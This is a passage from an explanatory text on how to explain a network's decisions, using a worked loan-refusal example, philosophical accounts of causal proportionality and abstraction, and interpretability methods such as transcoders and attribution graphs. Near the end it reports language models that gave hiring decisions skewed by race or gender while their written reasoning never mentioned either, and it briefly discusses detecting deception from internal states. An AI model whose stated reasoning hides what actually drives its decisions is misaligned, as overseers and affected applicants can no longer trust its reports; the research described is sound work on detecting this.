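A complete record of an official's brain would include millions of events that had nothing to do with Rosa's claim, and many others that helped to cause the refusal but aren't worth telling her about. A network raises the same problem. Five non-zero weights and three constants produced Maya's 0.24, and changing any one of them would have changed her score. In a large network, billions of weights could be called causes of a refusal on the same grounds. A letter listing all of them would be accurate, but few people would call it an explanation. Philosophers have looked for a rule for deciding what to leave out, so that the choice isn't just a matter of taste.

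### Pills, pegs and pigeons

Some facts don't belong in an explanation because they made no difference. In 1971 the philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so anyone who knew that Jones took them could have predicted the result with certainty. But the pills don't explain the result, because Jones would not have become pregnant without them either. A bank would be citing a similarly irrelevant fact if it told Maya that it had refused her because she scored below 0.5 and applied on a Tuesday. The bank does refuse everyone who does both, but with that score it would have refused her on any other day too.

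Other explanations are about the right things but include far too much detail. Hilary Putnam imagined a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A square peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could work this out from the position of every atom in the peg and the board. Putnam thought it much better to say that the peg and board are rigid and that the peg, which measures about 1.3 inches from corner to corner, is too wide for the round hole. Unlike the calculation, which covers only this peg, that explanation works whether the peg is wood or steel.

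A cause is proportional to its effect if its description contains enough detail to secure the effect and no more. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet target. As James Woodward explains in *Proportionality* (2021), "because it was scarlet" is too narrow, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Because it was coloured" is too broad, since she ignores blue and green. "Because it was red" gives about the right amount of detail.

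### Woodward's test

Woodward's theory of explanation, called interventionism, makes this idea more exact. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y in at least some circumstances. We explain an outcome by identifying changes that would have made it different.

The change has to be what Woodward calls an intervention. It must set the value of X, override whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to Y's other causes. Replacing the 0.4 on Maya's application with 0.1 is an intervention on her area's default rate. Moving house might not be, because she could also find a better-paid job in the new area, and her score would then rise for two reasons.

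In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman doubts that "cause" is the right word here. A trained model is a mathematical function, so its output follows from its input much as 4 follows from 2 + 2, and only the computer running it contains causes in the strict sense. But Buijsman accepts that people can investigate how outputs depend on inputs by changing the inputs, and keeps most of Woodward's method. Maya can use the method whether or not "cause" is the right word.

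In a 2010 paper, Woodward described proportionality as two requirements. An explanation should give accurate information about when the outcome would have been different, and only that information, so it shouldn't distinguish between causes that would have had the same result. We can apply these requirements to three reasons the bank might give Maya.

| Reason | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Your area's default rate was 0.4 | Too specific, because the bank would also have refused her at 0.3 or 0.25 |
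| Your area's default rate was above about 0.227, given your income and credit history | Proportional, because the bank would have refused her at any rate above this and approved her at any rate below it |
| At least one of your figures fell short of the ideal | Too broad, because the same is true of Jonas and Ana, whom the bank approved |

The bank could also send her the activations, 0.3 for h1 and 0.2 for h2. These would be accurate, but she couldn't do anything with them. She can't change h2 except by changing her area's default rate, and once she knows her three figures, the activations add nothing to her understanding of why she got that score.

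Maya's threshold of 0.227 depends on the bank's cut-off and on her income and credit history as well as on h2. For Ana, who has a longer credit history, the threshold is 0.44. An engineer might prefer a threshold of 0.2, since that is where h2 switches on, but at a rate of 0.21 Maya would have scored 0.525 and got the loan.

The right amount of detail also depends on what we are explaining. If Maya asked why she scored less than 0.54, the right answer would be that her area's rate was above 0.2. If she asked why she scored exactly 0.24, "because the rate was 0.4" would no longer be too specific, since no other rate would have given that score.

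### Narrow and broad descriptions that pass the test

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object to making proportionality a condition for a causal claim to be true. Suppose Y is 6 whether X is 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems wrong to call "Y is 6 because X is 3" false merely because 22 would have had the same effect. Similarly, Maya's rate of 0.4 led to her refusal, even though 0.3 would have too.

Woodward agrees, and now treats proportionality as a matter of degree. In *Proportionality* he separates two faults. An explanation can wrongly imply that an outcome depends on something, or it can omit some of the ways in which the outcome does depend on the cause. "Fell short of the ideal" has the first fault, because it implies that any imperfect applicant would be refused. "Your area's rate was 0.4" has the second. Another critic, Thomas Bontly, thinks proportionality is only a rule for helpful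 conversation and not part of causation itself. Even if he is right, the rule still applies to a refusal letter, because the letter is supposed to be helpful.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raises a more serious objection. Under Woodward's 2010 definition, each possible state of the cause must correspond to a different state of the effect. Suppose we explain Sophie's behaviour by saying that the target was scarlet rather than cyan. She pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so this narrow explanation meets the definition as well as "red rather than not red" does. A bank could likewise tell Maya that her area's rate was 0.4 rather than 0.1, the rate in Jonas's area, without telling her what would have happened at 0.25.

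Franklin-Hall argues that it would go much too far to fix this by requiring an explanation to cover every way the outcome could have come about. Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or applied an electric current to her cerebellum. Under that requirement, the best explanation of her pecking would be that the target was red or one of these other things happened. The equivalent for Maya would be "either your figures gave a score below 0.5, or a clerk mistyped them, or the bank had stopped lending", which covers a great many refusals but is almost useless to her. Franklin-Hall traces the problem to interventionism allowing anything with at least two possible states to be a cause.

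Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionists can rule out such lists because the purpose of explanation is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome. "Red" is specific enough to identify what somebody could have changed, and general enough to cover all the colours that would have had the same effect. The long list about Sophie obscures that the target's colour was the thing to change. This reply works well for refused applicants. They can learn which figure would have had to fall, and how far, from "your area's rate was above 0.227" but not from "your score was below 0.5".

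Brad Weslake suggested a different refinement, that an explanation is deeper if it applies to more possible situations. On this view, Putnam's geometric explanation is deeper than the atomic calculation. The statement about Maya's area applies both to her original network and to the version in which two units replace h1, whereas a list of activations applies to only one. But counting situations doesn't show which ones matter to Maya.

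Franklin-Hall points out that proportionality helps only with how finely to describe a factor, such as whether to give a crashed car's speed as 50 mph or as over 30 mph. It doesn't determine which factor to cite, so even with a perfect rule for the level of detail, the bank could still cite Maya's income or credit history instead of her area.

Complete mechanistic knowledge therefore gives exactly the right level of detail, but only after someone has chosen which outcome to explain, which factor to cite and what to hold fixed. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, agree with Woodward that a theory of causal reasoning should help people achieve their goals. If they are right, the best level of detail also depends on why Maya wants the answer.

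### When a simple account is true to the network

An applicant who gets a simplified account also needs some assurance that it describes the real network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, argue that a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a network, and not just a plausible story, only if intervening on the algorithm has the same results as intervening on the network.

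For example, we can check in five steps whether Maya's original network is a faithful simplification of the split version, in which h1a and h1b together replace h1.

1. List the variables in the detailed network, with the rule for calculating each one. Here they are the three inputs, h1a, h1b, h2 and the score.
2. Do the same for the simpler model, which has h1 in place of h1a and h1b.
3. Match each variable in the simpler model with its own group of variables in the network, and say how to translate their values. Here h1 corresponds to the pair h1a and h1b, and its value is their average. Every other variable corresponds to itself.
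4. Intervene on both. Force the pair to take certain values, and force h1 to take the translated value.
5. Calculate both scores and compare them.

In symbols, the requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed network and H is the simpler model. Lᵢ is the network after an intervention i, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simpler model, and τ translates the network's values into those of the simpler model. If this equation holds for every intervention that has a match, the simpler model is a "constructive abstraction" of the network.

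Suppose we take Maya's application but set the pair to its activations for Ana, 0.7 each. The split network's score is 0.3 + 0.28 + 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.56. Setting h1 to 0.7 in the simpler model also gives 0.56. The scores agree for any other values too, so the simpler model is faithful. Disabling h1a alone has no equivalent in the simpler model, because h1 isn't split there.

The same method can show that an account is false. Suppose the bank claimed that h1a and h1b measured only income. Maya and Ana have the same income, so replacing Maya's h1a and h1b activations with Ana's should not change Maya's score. But the swap raises it to 0.56 and gets her the loan, so the claim is false. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. An account's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it correctly predicts what the network will do.

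Trained networks rarely divide into such neat groups. Geiger and other researchers trained one on a task involving two pairs of objects, where the correct answer was yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The researchers couldn't find separate groups of units that did these checks. But when they described a layer's activity in rotated coordinates, with each variable a mixture of several units, they found that the network did follow the algorithm.

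### The mapping objection

Rotation is a fairly simple way to redescribe a network, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complex the redescription can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the same task. Their proof assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a list, that the input is recoverable from every layer, that every layer has some state leading to each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

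They also tested this. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently complex mapping, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The algorithm for comparing pairs of objects reached over 80% on a small network with random weights. Mappings limited to rotations and similar operations did not give such results, and came close to a perfect fit on the language task only once the model had finished training.

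The theorem does not apply to Maya's network, because h1 adds income to credit history and nobody can recover the two figures from the total. It might apply to a large network. Suppose one algorithm lowers an applicant's score directly because their area has a high default rate, while another uses the area to guess the applicant's ethnicity and lowers the score for that. If both algorithms make the same decisions about everyone, a network that makes those decisions counts as running both under an unrestricted mapping. The bank could then truthfully report that its network perfectly fits the more respectable algorithm.

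In the main reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that the network implements both algorithms in a minimal sense, since someone can use the mapping to control the network exactly as each algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such account is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. An account supports such predictions only if its variables correspond to how the system really works, and the variables in a contrived mapping are unlikely to.

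Sutter and colleagues partly agree. They describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting that relies on perfect information about the network and may fail on new inputs. A regulator could therefore make a bank choose its mapping using one group of applicants and test it unchanged on another. This would catch many contrived accounts, though perhaps not all.

Geiger and colleagues say it is hard to see what more than the minimal account someone could ask for if they only want to explain one narrowly defined behaviour of one system at one time. If Maya only wants to know which figures would have got her the loan, that is probably right, because the rival algorithms make the same decision about every applicant. But if she suspects the bank of using her area to guess her ethnicity, she needs to know which algorithm the network follows, and a perfect fit under an unrestricted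 mapping won't settle that.

More recent work has made the restrictions explicit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several mappings can connect the same network to the same simple model, and its definition allows only linear mappings of limited size. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is. Nobody has yet found a restriction that suits every purpose, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right one to vary with the system and the task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts, and think researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network's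 behaviour.

### Which reasons are the principal ones?

A lender that understood its network perfectly would still have to choose which factors to list on an American refusal notice. Shanklin and colleagues compare tests of faithfulness that can lead to different choices. Their proof uses a model with four factors and a score of 20. Three explanations weight the factors differently, and the two heaviest factors in each serve as its reasons.

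| Main factors | Error in predicting the effect of changing one factor (lower is better) | Score lost if only these two remain (lower is better) | Score lost if these two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test selects a different explanation because one checks whether an explanation predicts the effect of single changes, another checks whether its reasons are enough to support the result, and the third checks whether the result depends on those reasons. All the figures are correct, and complete mechanistic knowledge would supply every one of them.

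Shanklin and colleagues also examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved one, called the reference. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect. The factors with the largest averages go on the notice.

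The choice of reference can change which factor matters most. Suppose the bank compares Maya with a strong applicant who has an income of 0.8, a credit history of 0.8 and an area default rate of 0.2. Credit history then accounts for the largest part of the difference between their scores, at 0.40, followed by area at 0.30 and income at 0.24. If the bank instead uses the nearest set of figures that would just have earned approval, her area matters most, accounting for about 0.17 of the missing 0.26, while the other two account for just under 0.05 each.

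The Wells Fargo researchers allow the reference applicant to be either strong or close to the approval line, though they illustrate their method with a strong one. Shanklin and colleagues favour one close to the line, because a notice should explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving them. The official commentary on the American rule supports this with an example using applicants who only just passed.

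Factors that interact cause a further problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor would.

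Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If an applicant has two faults and either is enough for a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either fault. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender must justify its method by the notice's purpose. American notices exist partly to discourage discrimination and partly to help applicants improve their position or correct mistakes. If a clerk had mistyped Maya's area default rate, a notice that named only her credit history would give her no reason to check that rate.

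## Tracing an output through features and circuits

A lender can choose between true reasons only after somebody has found out what its network does. That takes a minute for Maya's network, but the engineer of a large network starts with billions of weights and has to discover the features and circuits. Researchers have developed a procedure for this, mostly on language models, the kind of network a lender might use to read applications containing letters and forms. Their results are the best indication of how far anyone is from complete mechanistic knowledge.

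### From recorded activity to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information from one token to another. Its other layers contain neurons that process the information at each token, much as the hidden units do in Maya's network. To trace an output, researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record the neurons' activations.

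It is hard to explain an output by looking at what each neuron responds to, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. If so, the features are patterns across neurons that researchers have to separate.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to do this. It rewrites each recorded pattern of activity as a sum of features from a very long list, with only a few active at a time. A transcoder is a close relative that receives the activity entering a layer and has to reproduce what the layer sends out. Its features therefore describe the layer's calculation and not only its state. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders to minimise the loss below, simplified here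 to a single layer:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

Loss = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The activity entering the layer |
| W_enc | Weights that measure how strongly each feature is present in x |
| JumpReLU | A rule that sets a value to zero unless it passes a threshold |
| aᵢ | The activation of feature i |
| W_dec,i | The pattern that feature i adds to the output; ‖W_dec,i‖ is its length |
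| y and ŷ | The layer's real output and the transcoder's version of it |
| λ | How much sparsity counts compared with accuracy |
| c | How quickly the penalty rises as a feature becomes active |

The loss has two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty for using many features at once. Because tanh rises from zero and levels off near 1, strengthening an active feature soon adds little to the penalty, while activating another one adds more. In the full version, each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. An autoencoder is trained with the same two-part objective, but it reconstructs x instead of y.

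Suppose the method has to rebuild an activity of 0.7 on each of two neurons from three features. "Bankruptcy" adds 1 to the first neuron, "unpaid rent" adds 1 to the second, and "job loss" adds 0.7 to both. Job loss at full strength gives exactly the right activity, and so do bankruptcy and unpaid rent together at 0.7 each. If c is 1, the penalty is 0.76λ for job loss and 1.21λ for the other two combined, so training favours job loss. This is reasonable if only a few things are usually true of a file at once. But a file that mentioned both a bankruptcy and unpaid rent could produce the same activity, and the researcher would read it as job loss.

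### Naming features and linking them

Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and checking which next words it makes more likely. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and features in late layers often make a particular word more likely, so both are fairly easy to name. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

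To see how features affect each other, the researchers make a copy of the model in which the transcoder's features replace the neurons. The copy isn't perfect, so for each prompt they add "error nodes" that supply what the features miss. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the original model produced. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

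The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The link from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between them. In Maya's network, the link from h2 to the score is 0.2 × −1.5 = −0.30, and the link from h1 is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. With the constant of 0.3, they add up to her score. The worked table of her refusal was already a small attribution graph.

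A language model's graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Researchers therefore prune it to the nodes that most influence the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so they also group similar features by hand. For example, when a model had to complete an acronym, three features responded to different forms of the word "digital". The researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

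### Removing and amplifying features

Names and links are hypotheses until somebody tests them. The standard test is to change a feature's activation in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Here are some tests on Maya's application:

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | Refused |
| h2 set to zero | 0.54 | Approved |
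| h2 doubled to 0.4 | −0.06 | Refused |
| h2 reversed to −0.2 | 0.84 | Approved |
| h1 set to zero | 0.00 | Refused |
| h1 doubled to 0.6 | 0.48 | Refused |

Removing h2 gets Maya the loan. Amplifying h2 lowers her score further, as expected if the unit counts against applicants. Doubling h1 leaves her just short of approval.

Reversing h2 is a less realistic test, because no application could give it a negative value. Ameisen and colleagues often used such reversals on language models. Reversals are good evidence of the direction in which a feature pushes the output, but the size of the effect doesn't show what would happen to a real applicant.

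### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

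The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

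The researchers then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. In the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppressing features alone, because damaging a model can ruin an answer for many reasons but is unlikely to produce the correct capital of another state.

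Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this figure is a rough judgement. They also warn that their published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues measured the fit in several ways, on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model with 18 layers.

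| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the uncorrected copy had the same most likely next token (18-layer model) | 50% |
| Average reconstruction error | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Completeness, for one sample graph | 0.80 |
| Replacement, for the same graph | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation between a feature's predicted influence on another and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |

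The 50% figure applies to fairly hard cases, in which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from known sources rather than error nodes. Replacement is stricter because it counts only influence that the researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. In the sample graph, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output.

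The corrected copy always agrees with the model, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the copy fails to reproduce, and this unexplained part is large. The agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two work in the same way. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged in the layers after that.

In an arithmetic example, the graph correctly showed which features control the last digit of a sum, but it couldn't be used to predict reliably which digit would result from suppressing them. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by several routes at once. Some estimate the size of the total, and another computes its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise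 have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

### The state of the method in late 2026

Later work has filled some of the gaps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns through the feature interactions that produce them, and added these explanations to attribution graphs. Naming and grouping features by hand is slow, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate it. Its tests covered one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores which layer a feature is in and how features influence one another. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* presents another automated method, which averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement on two questions about capitals.

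Some researchers now doubt that they need transcoders at all. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that poor network designs and weak tools made neurons look more jumbled than they were. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and nobody yet understood the remaining 2–4%. These shares depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it.

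Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and put in activity simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the repairable damage.

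These results are much better than researchers would have expected a few years ago, but random text is an easy comparison. A neuron labeled "bankruptcy" could pass just by not activating on recipes and football reports. The simulation is a harder test, and it left about a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired. Both tests examine single neurons, so they don't change the estimate that whole graphs are satisfying for one prompt in four.

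*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons in practical work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether interpretability techniques work on companies' models with unpublished designs, though some probably do.

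Meanwhile, two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. For example, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to monitor them. Neither team has shown that a full explanation is impossible, but fewer people may now be looking for one.

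### What a complete account would need

Complete mechanistic knowledge would leave no error nodes, but at present they can hide what a person wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and it refused. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They think this happened partly because the transcoder was trained on more ordinary text. A decision about an applicant with an unusual file might be hard to trace for the same reason.

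A complete account would also have to explain attention. When the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, their graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text after "(b)", without showing how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. A graph of a model choosing between "(a) approve" and "(b) refuse" could likewise fail to show why it chose one over the other. The later work on attention addresses this kind of gap but doesn't show that all such gaps have been closed.

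Features that stay inactive cause a different problem. Jonas got his loan because h2 stayed off, so a graph of the active units behind his approval would leave out h2. Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with features that make the model decline to answer, which turn off when the model recognises a name. They found these features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". In effect, they had to choose a foil, as Maya does when she compares herself with Jonas.

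The labels would also have to be right. In the arithmetic example, Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature as a feature for totals that end in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They found the mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of numbers below 100. Nobody could test a feature on every possible loan application. A label can also be too general. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a label such as "say 'during'" covers a group of more specific features that nobody has told apart.

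An attribution graph covers only one prompt, while complete knowledge would cover every possible application. Researchers can calculate fixed weights between features, but many of these weights never affect an output because they link features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got a clear general picture of two-digit addition from such weights, but found most of them difficult to understand.

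### Several circuits for one decision

Even if every part were labelled correctly, more than one circuit might seem to explain a decision. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything else and checking that the output stays the same. We can run this test on the split version of Maya's network, in which h1a and h1b together replace h1. Priya, another applicant, has an income of 0.8, a credit history of 0.5 and an area default rate of 0.1.

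| Units left on | Maya | Priya | Same decisions as the whole network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.24, refused | 0.94, approved | Yes |
| h1a and h2 | 0.12, refused | 0.62, approved | Yes |
| h1b and h2 | 0.12, refused | 0.62, approved | Yes |
| h1a only | 0.42, refused | 0.62, approved | Yes |
| h1b only | 0.42, refused | 0.62, approved | Yes |
| h1a and h1b | 0.54, approved | 0.94, approved | No |

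Four smaller circuits reproduce both decisions. Two of them don't contain h2, so anyone who relied on them would tell Maya that her area had nothing to do with her refusal, when in fact it caused the refusal. Adding Jonas to the test rules out all four, because his score in each is 0.42, which is a refusal. Testing more cases therefore helps, but someone has to think of cases that rule out the wrong circuits.

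In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied the problem systematically, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could fit the same network, which is also a problem for causal abstraction. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people can use it to predict and control the network.

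*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, offers a stricter standard. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate steps also match, layer by layer. The circuit with only h1a is behaviourally faithful for Maya and Priya, but it isn't explanatorily faithful, because it gives h2 an activation of zero for Maya when the real value is 0.2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a single ideal explanation of this kind for a given range of inputs, and that researchers can approach it more or less closely.

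Williams and colleagues, who reject the idea of one true division, point out that biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. For a refused applicant, their view and the idea of one true division differ less than they seem to. Maya's network can safely be described with either one unit or two in place of h1, because both descriptions correctly predict what would have happened if she had lived elsewhere. The circuit with only h1a wrongly predicts that she would still have been refused in Jonas's area, so a bank can reject it while accepting several other descriptions of its network.

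### Mechanisms in the biologist's sense

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it aims to produce. Such an explanation must be about the model itself, refer to what is really inside it, trace how causes lead to the output, and be possible to disprove by testing. The first condition excludes the bank's cut-off, which is outside the model, so even a perfect explanation of this kind would explain Maya's score but not why the bank refused her.

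The definition fits a view of explanation from the life sciences, where researchers explain what an organism does by identifying its parts, what each part does and how they work together. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that people should study complex AI systems the same way, because training produces an organisation that nobody designed. Researchers divide a task into smaller ones, find the part of the system responsible for each, and test the result by experiment. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also compare their research to biology rather than engineering.

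Kästner and Crook contrast this approach with methods that answer one narrow question at a time, such as LIME or a statement of what would have changed a decision. They accept that these methods are useful, but think that even many such answers won't reveal how a system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, an image-recognition model that identified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture doesn't explain why the model relied on it. Researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and let them predict others.

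*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies the same theory to deep networks and adopts its motto, "explaining why by explaining how". In Maya's case, the parts are the units, their activities are adding and applying thresholds, and their organisation is the set of weighted connections. Knowing how these produced her score of 0.24 explains why it was low, but not why a lender should count her area. Rabiza adds that practical interests determine how far down an explanation should go. An engineer may need an explanation in terms of individual neurons, while features are usually enough for an applicant.

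Tracing an output through features and circuits assumes that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they succeed on new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that the project is intractable without it. The conjecture may fail for networks near the Type 2 end of Marr's spectrum.

Williams and colleagues discuss three open problems to which they think philosophers can contribute. One is how to divide up a network. Another is how to detect deception from its internal states, which requires an account of what would count as a machine lying. The third is what a feature is. Researchers use the word both for a part of the network and for what that part represents, and Williams and colleagues want to keep the two meanings separate. In Maya's network, the part is h2, which an engineer can locate and remove. But h2 might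 represent an area's default rate or, where area tracks ethnicity, an applicant's ethnic group. Setting h2 to zero gets Maya her loan whichever it represents.

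## What inspection of networks has shown about decisions on people

Researchers have run tests like the one on h2 in language models that judge job applicants, borrowers and patients. Most of these tests concern race or gender, partly because it is easy to change the name on an application without changing anything else.

### Race and gender in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used 111 real résumés and changed the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

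With short, simple prompts, the models selected candidates from all groups for interview at nearly the same rate. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

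Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had reversed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

Next they edited the internal activity of four models with published weights. They averaged each model's activity over made-up applications from each group and treated the difference between the averages as a direction for race or gender. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1.

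The same edit on Maya's network would fix h2 at 0.1, halfway between her 0.2 and Jonas's zero. Both applicants would then score 0.39, and the bank would refuse both. The edit would remove the difference between them, but wouldn't show which of the original decisions was right.

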